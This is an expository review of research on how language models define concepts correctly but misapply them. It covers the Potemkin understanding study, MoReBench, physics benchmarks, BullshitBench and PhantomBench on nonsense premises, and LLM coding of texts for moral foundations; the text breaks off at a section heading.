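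Unpublished problems are a better test of the claim about written sources, because a model can't have found their answers in human writing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly solved 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics on the benchmark TheoPhysEval. The Monty Hall paper's explanation is hard to apply to that result. Only the part of Collins's argument about choosing the question remains, since physicists had already decided what the problems should ask. A model evidently doesn't need to belong to the community to apply a theory whose conditions are written down, but it may still be at a disadvantage where specialists haven't written them down.

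### What each account predicts

These accounts don't exclude one another, but they predict different patterns of error. Nobody in the sources above tested these predictions on theories.

| Account | Models should misapply theories most when | What should reduce the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The case resembles a famous theory's usual examples but lacks a relation the theory requires | Training on pairs of similar cases that need different theories |
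| Grading | The user demands a theory and the case leaves out information needed to choose one | A stated cost for a wrong theory, and credit for saying that none fits |
| Indifference to truth | The reader can't tell whether the theory fits | Feedback from people who have checked the fit |
| Missing membership | Specialists haven't written down when the theory applies | Access to specialists' discussions |

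An experimenter could test some of these explanations with a single set of payoffs. If association causes the errors, retelling a stag hunt as a story about suspicious prisoners should produce more wrong answers, even though the payoffs stay the same. If grading causes them, there is no reason to expect that effect, but there should be fewer wrong answers when the question states a penalty for them. To test for indifference, the experimenter could ask the same model to pick the game from a list and then to write advice for a manager. If the model picks the stag hunt from the list but writes about the prisoner's dilemma, it has the right answer available and isn't using it. If it gets both wrong, it has made an honest mistake, in that its claims match its beliefs.

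Missing membership is the least likely explanation of the data-sharing error, because any game theory textbook gives the conditions for a prisoner's dilemma. It is more plausible in fields such as moral psychology, where trained coders may rely on much that the written definition leaves out when they decide what counts as an appeal to "care".

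## Tests that compare defining a concept with applying it

The model in the data-sharing case could define a prisoner's dilemma and still misidentify one. Several research groups have measured how often this happens. The simplest method is to ask a model to define a concept and then apply it, and to count how often a wrong answer follows a correct definition.

### Correct definitions and wrong answers

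Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) gave this test to seven models in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. The title refers to Potemkin villages, which are facades with nothing behind them. In the paper's first example, GPT-4o correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, and then writes lines that don't rhyme. When the researchers ask about those lines, it recognises that they don't rhyme. The researchers consider such failures harder to catch than false facts.

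The researchers chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as the haiku, nine ideas from game theory such as the Nash equilibrium, and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. Most are narrower than a theoretical framework, but some are parts of one. For example, strict dominance is the game theory concept that explains why refusing to cooperate is the better move in a prisoner's dilemma whatever the other player does.

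Each model defined each concept, and the researchers accepted 94.2% of the 224 definitions. The models then had to apply the concepts in three tasks. In classification, a model had to judge whether an example was an instance of the concept. Economics PhD students wrote the examples for game theory. For the biases, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists voted on whether each post showed a given bias. In generation, a model had to produce an example that met extra conditions, such as showing two biases but not a third. In editing, a model had to change an example so that it became an instance of the concept or stopped being one.

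The "potemkin rate" is the share of these tasks that a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly. For classification, the researchers doubled this share so that 1 would represent guessing, which gets half the questions right. The overall rates were 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. The models misclassified 27.5% of the examples, so classification was the easiest task even though its published rate is the highest. The table gives the undoubled error rates by field, averaged over the seven models.

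| Field | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

In game theory, the models were better at recognising examples than in the other fields, but much worse at producing them. Recognising strict dominance only requires comparing payoffs, while producing a game that meets a specification can require algebra. One task asked for a game in which player 1, at equilibrium, takes the first action with a set probability, say 0.3. That probability has to make player 2's two actions equally good, so the model must adjust player 2's payoffs, though adjusting player 1's might seem more natural. Suppose player 2's actions pay 8 and 1 when player 1 takes the first action, and 2 and 5 otherwise. Both are then worth 3.8, because 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 5. A model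 could understand the concept and still make a mistake here. The samples are also tiny. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, but each gave at most nine answers.

The results for biases have a different weakness, which is that some of the 35% may be reasonable disagreement. A model that invents its own story can make the sunk cost fallacy obvious, but it's much less clear whether a real post about a secretive girlfriend shows "naive cynicism". The official answer is the one that at least two of the three psychologists gave.

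A model's answers about a concept might be wrong in the same way every time, or they might contradict each other. To distinguish these, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write true and false examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate query to classify its own examples. The answers were contradictory in about 11% of cases (again after halving the published score), ranging from 1.5% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. The rate was 2% for DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, and 6.5% for DeepSeek-V3. Consistent answers can still be wrong, however, and R1 failed more of the editing tasks than V3 (52% compared with 36%).

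The researchers also automated the test, starting from questions in MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. When a model answered a question correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them and graded the answers. It also had to insert a subtle mistake into an answer and grade that version. In 31% of cases, the model didn't give the expected grade. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model that rejects its own answer must have gotten either the answer or the grade wrong. This reasoning doesn't work for the altered answers. If a model fails to insert a real mistake and then rightly accepts the result, the procedure still counts that as misunderstanding the concept.

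### What a definition shows about people

Teachers usually take a good definition as a sign of understanding, and the paper formally describes when they should. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that labels every possible definition or example as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might actually have. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer all correctly only if their interpretation is *f*\*. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get the middle line wrong every time, so asking for a definition exposes the mistake. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every keystone question correctly but mislabels some other definition or example.

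The experiment uses a definition as the keystone, which assumes that people who can define a concept can also use it. The researchers didn't test any people. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students memorise definitions to pass exams without understanding them. Sarah, the physics student who had "memorized" that Styrofoam is an insulator, is a small example of the problem. If people often define concepts that they can't use, then a definition isn't a keystone, and the models' failures aren't potemkins by the paper's own definition. (The post also criticises the doubling of the classification rates, but its corrected table halves the other two columns as well, so it reports 20% where the real error rate is 40%.)

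Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In a further analysis, they credited a model with a concept only if it had also classified several examples correctly, and found that its later performance was only modestly better. This is good evidence that the models' knowledge was patchy, but showing that people's knowledge is less patchy would require giving people the same tasks. The LessWrong author doubts that people would fail 20 to 30% of the time. That seems right for haikus, but less certain for the pseudocertainty effect.

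The missing comparison with people matters less to someone who just wants to know whether to trust a model. A reader who assumed that a correct definition meant a correct application would have been wrong about these models quite often, regardless of how people would have done.

There is also a philosophical reason to expect a gap between defining a concept and applying it. *Evidence-Based Education and Beyond* (2026) describes the structuralist account of theories, which Sneed developed for theoretical physics in 1971. On this account, a theory is a mathematical structure together with examples of the parts of reality it should cover, and researchers have to test whether the structure applies to those examples. Someone who can recite the structure but doesn't know where it applies has learned only part of the theory.

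### Reasoning under a named ethical theory

*MoReBench* (2025) grades how models reason about moral dilemmas, because a dilemma can have several defensible conclusions. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, and a second expert reviewed each list. In one dilemma, the leader of a Himalayan research expedition must decide whether to continue when Alex, the most reliable climber, shows signs of altitude sickness. The criteria for this dilemma include weighing at least two competing values (weight +3) and recommending that Alex be left behind (weight −3).

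For a separate set of 150 dilemmas, the models had to reason under one of five ethical theories, and the experts wrote criteria for that theory alone. Benthamite act utilitarianism adds up the consequences for everyone, so medical benefits to many future patients could outweigh the danger to Alex. Scanlonian contractualism is based on principles nobody could reasonably reject, and it compares the strongest complaints individuals could make without adding up benefits across people. A model that defended the climb by totalling the lives it might save, and called this contractualism, would be mislabelling a utilitarian argument.

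The score is the weight of the criteria that an answer satisfies as a share of the total weight:

score = Σ|*w*|*c* / Σ|*w*|

Here *w* is a criterion's weight, and *c* is 1 if the answer satisfies it and 0 if not. An answer satisfies a negative criterion by avoiding the fault. With weights of +3, +2 and −3, an answer that meets the first, misses the second and avoids the fault scores 6/8, or 75%. (The formula printed in the paper doesn't penalise faults if one reads it literally. This version follows the paper's description, in which a perfect answer gets 100 and the worst possible answer gets 0.)

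The models did better on average under Kantian deontology (65.9%) and act utilitarianism (64.8%) than under Aristotelian virtue ethics (58.0%) and Gauthierian contractarianism (56.7%), which derives moral rules from a bargain among self-interested people. The researchers suggest that the first two theories may be more common in academic writing, or that training on human feedback may favour them. The first explanation fits the idea that models learn famous theories better.

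The differences are statistically significant, but that doesn't show what caused them. Each theory had its own 30 dilemmas and its own list of criteria, and some lists may have been harder to meet. An automated judge decided which criteria each answer met. The researchers checked the judge against human experts for three models and for two types of dilemma, but didn't report its accuracy for each theory. Its lowest F1 score, which penalises both missed criteria and criteria credited by mistake, was about 76 out of 100.

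The differences between models were larger. Under virtue ethics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9% and Qwen3-235B scored 74.7%. But the main results come from "thinking traces", the text a model writes before its final answer. Companies with closed models usually release only a summary of this text, which may omit considerations that the model used. High-quality arguments that experts wrote for 30 of the general dilemmas averaged only 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, so a score of 65% does not mean that a model got a third of the theory wrong.

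The test measures whether a model can follow a theory it has to use. It didn't compare definitions with applications, so it can't give a potemkin rate. It also can't show whether a model recognizes when a theory fits a case, since an ethical theory such as utilitarianism is supposed to cover every moral choice. The criteria closest to requiring a warrant come from the main set of dilemmas, and concern whether an answer justifies how its considerations combine to support the conclusion. Models satisfied 47.9% of these, compared with 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice. The comparison makes models look better on harm than they are, because a model can satisfy many of those criteria by leaving something out.

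### Newer models

Neither paper tested a model from 2026. More recent studies show that the problem persists, but they use different tasks, so their results can't be used to measure a trend.

*KLEAR* (2026), a Korean-language benchmark published in November, separates knowing from applying more carefully than the Potemkin test. Its questions come in matched sets that require the same knowledge but differ in how demanding it is to apply. None of the eight models did better on the most demanding questions than on those one level down. When the researchers supplied the knowledge, most errors at the middle level were resolved, and seven of the models reached at least 83.3% accuracy there. Some errors remained at the top level, where accuracy ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%. Adding statements about how the knowledge applied raised top-level accuracy by another 2.9 to 15.3 points.

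*KnowledgeBerg* (2026), which tests reasoning over complete sets of items, also found that missing knowledge alone couldn't explain the errors. The gap can be much wider in questions about other people's minds. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared explicit questions about mental states with questions that apply them to behaviour and judgment. On one benchmark, models scored between 21.0 and 71.9 percentage points lower on the applied questions. However, "theory of mind" is an ability, and using it doesn't require choosing or even naming a theory.

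Leading models seem to fail in more specific ways. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), models worked out the rules of a physical world, rewrote them in a form they could use, and made predictions. Claude Opus 4.7 failed two of its five trials because it stated a rule correctly but then dropped or distorted it in the rewrite, which is close to the error discussed here. GPT-5.5 got the content right in all five trials but failed three because it organised its rules badly. Five trials per model are too few to estimate a failure rate.

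*Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) describes a possible mechanism. After extra training on new facts, models could recall the facts but not combine them in reasoning. The facts were stored in early or late layers and didn't reach the middle layers, where the reasoning happened. Moving the stored information recovered much of the lost accuracy. If definitions behave in the same way, a model could recite one while the part of the network that judges a case had no access to it. The study tested only newly added facts, so its findings may not apply to a definition like that of a Nash equilibrium, which presumably appears thousands of times in a model's training data.

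### Nearly perfect physics

GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 49 of 50 theoretical physics problems from *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can state theories but not use them. The researchers asked specialists for research problems with unpublished answers. Many contributors took a problem from one of their recent papers and changed it so that the old answer no longer helped. To solve it, a model had to find the right technique and adapt it to the new case.

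One of these problems involves a black hole in a four-dimensional spacetime, while the closest published paper covers five dimensions. Adapting the calculation took one of that paper's authors about a day. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used formulas from the paper without making the changes that four dimensions required. This is a clear case of out-of-context hallucination, because the formulas are correct and come from the most relevant paper but don't hold in four dimensions. GPT-6 Astra got the right answer.

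So models can make this error in physics too, and stronger ones make it less often. On the same 50 problems, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 34, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 27 and GLM 21. Astra still solved 46 without web access, so looking up papers wasn't the main reason for its success. Progress has also been fast, since *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) reported in February 2025 that models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 failed to solve most of its research-level problems. The two sets of problems are different, but that is unlikely to explain such a large change.

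Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once in each condition and graded only the final answers, so they could have missed a bad argument that reached the right answer. Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so answers may have leaked. But the answers were numbers that would be hard to guess, and lucky reasoning or leaks would not easily explain 49 of them.

The five agents all faced the same problems, so their scores show that ability matters. The difference between physics and moral psychology probably also depends on the fields. The physicists wanted answers that a program could check, so they turned most formulas into numbers. When several of Astra's answers disagreed with the official solutions, the specialists rechecked their work and found that the mistakes were their own. If a model disagrees with three psychologists about naive cynicism, the psychologists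 can discuss it and vote again, but they have no calculation to redo.

There is some evidence for this within the same models. The seven models in the Potemkin experiment misclassified 21% of the game theory examples and 35% of the bias examples, although they could define concepts from both fields. MoReBench scores had almost no correlation with scores on four popular benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and coding. Skill at problems with checkable answers didn't seem to make a model good at moral reasoning, at least as measured by the experts' criteria.

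A model's ability is difficult to separate completely from the field it is tested on, because developers can automatically reward correct answers only where a program can recognise them. A field that states its conditions precisely is therefore easier to train on as well as to grade. Testing GPT-6 Astra on the original 32 concepts would be the most informative experiment. If its errors about games almost disappeared while its errors about biases stayed near a third, the problem would lie in the field or in the psychologists' labels. If both fell together, the earlier results would mostly reflect the limits of older models. Such a fall seems possible for literary techniques, where a model can count syllables, but less likely for the Reddit posts.

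### Choosing the concept

Even perfect scores on the Potemkin tasks wouldn't show that a model chooses theories well, because the questions name the concept. A model asked whether a game has a strictly dominant strategy has been told which concept to apply. In the data-sharing case, the manager never mentioned the prisoner's dilemma, so the model had no named concept to check. MoReBench has the same limitation, because a model told to reason as a Kantian doesn't have to decide whether Kant's theory is useful.

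Choosing a concept from a long list can also be harder than judging whether a single concept fits. Suppose a model makes the yes-or-no judgment correctly 90% of the time, and only one of 32 concepts fits a case. If it judged each concept separately and its errors were independent, it would wrongly accept about three of the other 31 on average, and would reject all 31 only about 4% of the time (0.9³¹ ≈ 0.04). This estimate is crude because a model can compare concepts and pick the best, but it shows why a respectable score on yes-or-no questions doesn't guarantee a good choice from a long list. Coders face this kind of choice when they assign moral foundations to a text.

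The physics problems come closer to testing choice, since some don't specify the method. The one that Astra missed was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve. This requires working back from the data to a law, which is more like choosing a theory than applying one. None of the five agents solved it, but this is weak evidence because Chandra and colleagues admit that the solution depends partly on a play on the terms in the question. They also say that, in their experience, agents have poor taste in research problems and are bad at switching to a simpler problem when the original is too hard, but they haven't measured either.

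A proper test of whether a model can choose the right theory would present cases without naming any concept, and would include some cases that no available theory fits. None of the experiments above does both. BullshitBench comes close to the second requirement, because its questions sound theoretical but the right response is to say that they make no sense.

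## Tests with nonsense questions that sound theoretical

Peter Gostev created BullshitBench to test whether models challenge questions with nonsensical premises or just answer them. He publishes the questions, the models' answers and the grades in *BullshitBench v2*, under the account name petergpt. Version 2 has 100 questions, 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. They use real technical vocabulary and 13 techniques for producing nonsense, two of which directly involve theories.

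In a "plausible nonexistent framework" question, the user wants help with a method that nobody has proposed. Here is an invented example: "Our software team is at stage three of the Brandt-Okoye release ladder. Should we stop adding features yet?" The ladder doesn't exist, so a good reply would say so and perhaps ask what the team is trying to decide.

A "misapplied mechanism" question uses a real mechanism where it can't work. Suppose a lawyer asks how much longer, according to the Arrhenius equation, the firm's contracts will stay enforceable if the firm keeps its archive five degrees cooler. The Arrhenius equation relates the speed of a chemical reaction to temperature, and it even applies to the contracts' paper, which decays more slowly in a cold room. But a contract's legal force doesn't depend on a chemical reaction, so cooling the archive can't extend it.

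A model that worked out an answer for the lawyer would come close to out-of-context hallucination, because the theory is real but the case lacks what the theory requires. Giving advice about the release ladder is more like inventing a source. BullshitBench's overall score combines all 13 techniques, so it doesn't measure misapplied theory alone.

### Grades and results

Three automated judges (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade each answer. Each judge gives 2 points if the model plainly rejected the premise ("clear pushback"), 1 if it raised problems but still worked with the premise ("partial challenge"), and 0 if it treated the question as valid ("accepted nonsense"). The final score is the mean of the three judges' scores.

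In May 2026, Gostev added results for GPT-5.5 chat. Of its 100 answers, 34 contained clear pushback, 39 contained a partial challenge and 27 (27%) accepted the nonsense. On the 55 general questions of version 1, the same model's counts were 8, 20 and 27 (49%). Because the rate differs between the two sets, neither percentage is a general rate of accepting nonsense.

Before the third quarter of 2025, models from every developer accepted nonsense at least half the time, according to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*. Arena, the company where Gostev works, has published results for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The table gives the share of answers with clear pushback for successive models from three developers.

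| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 43% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 79% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 91% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 15% | Gemini 3 Pro: 48% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 37% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 12% | | GPT-5.4: 48% |

Arena concludes that OpenAI's and Google's models haven't improved much, which seems harsh given that OpenAI's rate quadrupled. Larger models do better on average, but size doesn't reliably predict a model's score. Qwen 3.5 scored 78% with 397 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), while DeepSeek V3.2 scored 13% with 685 billion. Arena infers that developers can train models to reject nonsense, and the jump between Claude versions makes that plausible. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores are better evidence of how fast the behaviour can change than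 of how today's models compare.

Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, an independent critique of the benchmark, used 8,000 answers to check whether the judges favour models from their own developers. The Claude judge scored Anthropic's models slightly lower than the other two judges did. The GPT judge scored OpenAI's models about 0.26 points higher than the others did, which if anything makes Claude's lead look smaller.

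All three judges gave the same grade to about 70% of the answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.80 when it took the order of the grades into account. Ashita Orbis calls this borderline, but researchers usually accept values above 0.67 for tentative conclusions.

A more serious weakness is that all 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that replied "that makes no sense" to everything would get a perfect score.

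### Why models go along with a bad premise

A model may answer a nonsense question because it can't tell that the premise is false, or because the wording leads it to assume the premise is true. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) separated these possibilities using 62,411 names of things that don't exist. Jung and Gonen made the names by recombining pieces of real ones, such as changing "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents.

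Six widely used open models failed to express doubt or decline 16.2% of the time when asked whether these made-up things existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what the names meant. The gap was wider for the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash, which failed on 6.3% of questions about whether a term existed and 41.6% of questions about its meaning. A model can therefore have some ability to recognise a made-up term but not use it when the question assumes the term is real.

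Jung and Gonen also tested common, real concepts, which BullshitBench doesn't do. The models that declined most often on fake concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been general caution. BullshitBench could control for this by pairing each nonsense question with a similar question that makes sense. For example, the archive question would make sense if the lawyer asked about the contracts' paper instead of their legal force.

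Models also seem readier to accept a premise when it lets them answer the question. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added unsupported premises to arithmetic problems. One problem was to find how many dollars Jones would make in total, but it gave no price. When the added premise was that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that there was no financial information. When the premise was that Jones sold each item for $3, the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42.

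Across four models, usable premises reduced the share of answers that called the question unanswerable by 8 to 30 percentage points. The models were fairly small (up to 26 billion parameters). Also, $42 is a good answer if the asker is entitled to set the price, and Madiraju likewise notes that people ordinarily accept what the other person in a conversation takes for granted. The result still suggests why a fake framework can be so effective. The release ladder includes a "stage three", and a model can build advice on that as easily as it can multiply by 3.

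### Whether longer reasoning helps

Reasoning for longer before answering doesn't reliably help models catch more nonsense on BullshitBench. Ashita Orbis compared 25 pairs of results, each from the same model at two reasoning settings. More reasoning raised the score in eight pairs, lowered it in 11 and made no significant difference in six. Most of the average effects were small. On the two-point scale, Anthropic's models gained an average of 0.04 and OpenAI's lost 0.09, but models from Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi, lost 0.27.

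Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they get, so they use the extra effort to construct an answer instead of checking whether the question should be answered. Ashita Orbis attributes much of the problem to the grading. The judges have to consider whether the answer outweighs the pushback, and a long answer can obscure an objection that the model did make.

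The data only modestly support this second explanation. For models not made by Anthropic, reasoning lengthened answers by an average of 155 characters, when a typical answer was already about 4,000 characters long. The correlation between the change in length and the change in score was −0.38, so length accounts for about 14% of the variation in score changes. Accepting a premise may also be what lengthens the answer, since it gives the model more to write about.

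Other tests suggest that the problem isn't specific to BullshitBench's grading. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reasoning training made models worse at declining unanswerable questions, even in mathematics and science. Models expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also compared reasoning models with versions without reasoning training, and attributed the failure to abstain to that training. As the title indicates, rewarding efficient reasoning during training can reduce this failure.

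Training a model to reason is different from letting a trained model reason for longer, however. In PhantomBench, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B made up meanings for 55% of the fake terms at its low reasoning setting and 41% at its medium one. (These rates cover only the answers it finished, and at the medium setting it often ran out of space.)

### The "fiduciary intensity" answer

The best case against BullshitBench's grading comes from a legal question about the "fiduciary intensity" of parts of a board resolution. Company directors have fiduciary duties, such as acting in good faith and in the company's interest, but lawyers don't measure the intensity of these duties paragraph by paragraph. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that the phrase "is not a standard legal term". It then defined the phrase as the degree to which a passage requires the board to exercise good faith, prudence and loyalty,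 and built a scoring scheme on that definition. All three judges gave this answer a score of 0.

This was arguably a helpful reading. People often need a word for something that has no standard name, and anyone may define a new term as long as they say they're doing so. The user may have wanted to know which parts of the resolution the directors should read most carefully. A lawyer might have guessed the same thing and offered a rough checklist. The answer was also honest about the term, unlike most failing answers.

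The problem is that the model then gave scores. A score suggests that something has been measured, but the law provides no way to combine good faith, prudence and loyalty into one number, and attaches no consequence to a high one. In Toulmin's terms, no warrant connects the score to any legal conclusion. A user who copies the scores into a memo may well leave out the remark that the term isn't standard, and the directors will then think they have a legal assessment. Ashita Orbis accepts this point and grants that noticing a problem does little for safety if the user never gets a correction.

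The answer's scoring scheme was a mistake, but the judges' score of 0 was too harsh. By the benchmark's own description, a partial challenge flags problems and still engages with the premise, and this answer did both. The judges followed more detailed instructions, which assign 0 to an answer that reinterprets nonsense as a metaphor and then proceeds. A better answer could have kept the checklist while explaining that the ratings were the model's own and had no legal meaning.

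Correcting such cases would hardly change the rankings. A search for explicit phrases such as "not a real concept" found them in 194 of the 3,242 answers with the lowest grade, or 6%. Regrading all 194 as partial challenges would raise the average for OpenAI's models from 0.769 to 0.782 and for Anthropic's from 1.352 to 1.364. A broader search that included words like "metaphor" found possible signs of recognition in 25% of the failures. But those extra words were more common in failing answers than in successful ones, and an answer can use them without objecting to the question, as in "I love this metaphor."

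### When the model chooses the theory

Another answer in the critique is closer to the data-sharing case, because the model introduced the theories itself. A legal question asked for an elasticity, which in economics is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1%. Without extended reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro replied "There is zero attributable elasticity" and got full marks. With extended reasoning, it called the question magnificent, proposed to answer it using cognitive fluency theory, signaling theory and the psychology of litigation, and got 0.

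The longer answer looks like out-of-context hallucination, though Ashita Orbis treats it as a sign of deeper understanding that the grading punished. Cognitive fluency concerns how easily people process information, and signaling theory concerns how people convey qualities that others can't observe directly. Both are real and might be relevant to how a judge reads a legal brief. But naming them doesn't produce the elasticity that the user asked for, and the model's enthusiastic tone makes the user less likely to notice that it's missing.

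BullshitBench detects this error only when a model uses a real theory to make sense of a nonsense question. In the data-sharing case, the manager's figures were coherent and the request for advice was reasonable, but the model introduced the bad premise that the departments were in a prisoner's dilemma. A model could reject all 100 of Gostev's questions and still make this mistake.

The mistake was also much subtler than applying chemistry to contract law. The departments' payoffs met three of the four conditions for a prisoner's dilemma, and a model that has learned to flag absurd questions may still not check the fourth.

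## Theories used to code texts, and checking them part by part

Social scientists often want to know how many texts express an idea that word searches can't find reliably, such as respect for authority. They define the idea in a codebook, and trained people read each text and mark whether it expresses the idea. Researchers call this coding, and many now give the codebook to a language model instead of to trained people, because a model can code thousands of texts for a few dollars.

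Each code is a claim that part of a theory applies to a case. The researcher names and defines the theory, so the model only has to judge the fit. A model that marks a comment as "authority" because it contains the word "police" makes the same error as one that calls a stag hunt a prisoner's dilemma because two wary parties are involved. The code may well be right anyway, since many comments about the police do take a moral view of authority.

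Authority in this sense is a construct, a theoretical quality that a reader has to infer because nobody can observe it directly. A measurement has construct validity to the degree that it captures the intended construct. Researchers usually check a model by comparing its codes with those of human coders. Close agreement makes the model a reliable substitute for human coders on similar texts, but it doesn't show how the model reached its codes.

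*Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) illustrates this with a 2019 experiment by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, who trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When two sentences share most of their words, one usually follows from the other, so a model can do well by counting shared words. The researchers then wrote cases where this shortcut fails. For instance, "the nurse was thanked by the patient" doesn't imply "the nurse thanked the patient". The models scored below 10% on these cases, while guessing would have given 50%.

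People and models can also agree because they make the same mistake. Pita describes a study in which ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and scored the daters' attraction to each other. ChatGPT's scores correlated with the human raters' at 0.21 to 0.35, but both correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both had taken negative phrases as signs of rejection, which they weren't in these transcripts. This is a single study, and it tested prediction, not coding.

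### Hopes for a child

Plain accuracy is misleading when a code is rare, so researchers usually report an F1 score. Suppose 50 of 1,000 comments express authority. A coder who marks none of them is 95% accurate and useless. Now suppose a model marks 100 comments and is right about 30. Its precision, the share of its marks that are right, is 0.30. Its recall, the share of real cases that it found, is 30 out of 50, or 0.60. F1 combines the two:

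F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 ranges from 0, for a coder who finds no real cases, to 1, for a perfect coder. Here it is 0.40, even though the model is 91% accurate.

*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) uses 2,407 interviews in which Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh and their Bangladeshi hosts talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Sociologists coded 789 of the interviews, and the researchers kept 200 of these for testing. Some of the 19 codes rest on the philosopher Agnes Callard's distinction between ambition, such as wanting a child to become a doctor, and aspiration, such as wanting the child to live with dignity.

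ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, averaged an F1 of 0.41, and two versions of Llama 2 averaged 0.29 and 0.27. Much smaller models that the researchers trained on the sociologists' codes averaged 0.54. A 2025 journal version by Ashwin and colleagues also covers Llama 3. Pita counts four language models in that version and gives the same best score.

The language models applied most codes too often, and overused some far more than others. Secular aspirations came up about 1.2 times as often as religious ones in the sociologists' codes, but about 3 times as often in ChatGPT's. Pita reports that the models' errors varied with characteristics of the interviewees on ten of the 19 codes, compared with one code for the small trained models. According to the sociologists' codes, refugees expressed low educational ambitions more often than hosts did. ChatGPT's codes showed a difference in the opposite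 direction, but it wasn't significant. They also suggested that parents had low ambitions for sons more often than for daughters, which the sociologists' codes didn't support.

Random errors would mostly cancel out in a comparison like this with a large sample, but errors of this kind can produce a finding that isn't in the interviews.

The small models had an advantage, though, because they learned from hundreds of interviews that the same sociologists had coded. They could pick up coding habits that aren't in the codebook, while the language models got a definition and four examples per code. The small models also didn't apply Callard's distinction. They were statistical classifiers working from numerical summaries of the wording, and they still made fewer biased errors, so a lack of bias isn't evidence that a coder used the theory either. Even the instructions blurred the distinction,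 since those for "religious aspirations" listed attending a madrasa and becoming an Islamic scholar, which are about as concrete as becoming a doctor.

### "Care" and "authority"

Moral foundations theory holds that people base their moral judgments on a few core concerns, including care (protecting others from harm) and authority (respect for legitimate leaders, rules and social order). Several groups have tested models on the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, a set of 16,123 comments that human coders marked for each foundation.

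In *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis* (2024), Steve Rathje and colleagues found that GPT-4 was at least 89.9% accurate on every foundation. Most of that accuracy came from correctly marking comments as not containing the foundation, and its F1 for care was only 0.53. Pita adds that when GPT-4 was asked a separate yes-or-no question about each foundation, it found only about 15% of the comments that human coders had marked as authority.

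Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models meet moral values*, asked GPT-4 about all the foundations together. This time it marked authority much too often, and according to Pita only 13 to 19% of those marks were right. But besides rewording the question, Bulla and colleagues had also dropped the comments on French politics and those whose coders were unsure, and merged two of the foundations.

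*Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* (Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues, 2024) makes a cleaner comparison. As Pita reports it, the researchers kept the texts the same and added worked examples to the prompt. Without the examples, the model marked authority 96% more often than the human coders did, and with them, 38% less often. Care stayed stable across all three studies.

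Pita concludes that a coder whose errors reverse direction when the wording changes isn't measuring authority, which seems a little too strong. Authority is hard for people to code too. In Bulla and colleagues' comparison, the best human coder's F1 against the other coders was 0.67 for authority and 0.87 for care. If a concept is rare and has a vague boundary, a model could grasp it roughly and still mark far more comments when a prompt slightly lowers its threshold for applying the label. The best model's F1 for authority was 0.25, which is harder to excuse.

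One simple explanation for the difference between the two foundations is that the model reacts to surface features, such as particular words. People who write about suffering in a moral argument usually object to it, so a model that reacts to the words will often be right about care. But words like "president", "law" and "order" are common in ordinary political talk, most of which takes no moral view of authority.

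*Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (Pita, 2026) reports that the human codes have a fault too: the released corpus contains duplicate rows that gave some coders two votes on the same comment. Removing the duplicates cut the number of authority codes from 1,063 to 663, and the corpus's creators confirmed the problem. If the earlier studies counted votes from the released file, some of the cases that GPT-4 "missed" were ones that most coders hadn't marked.

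### Rituals

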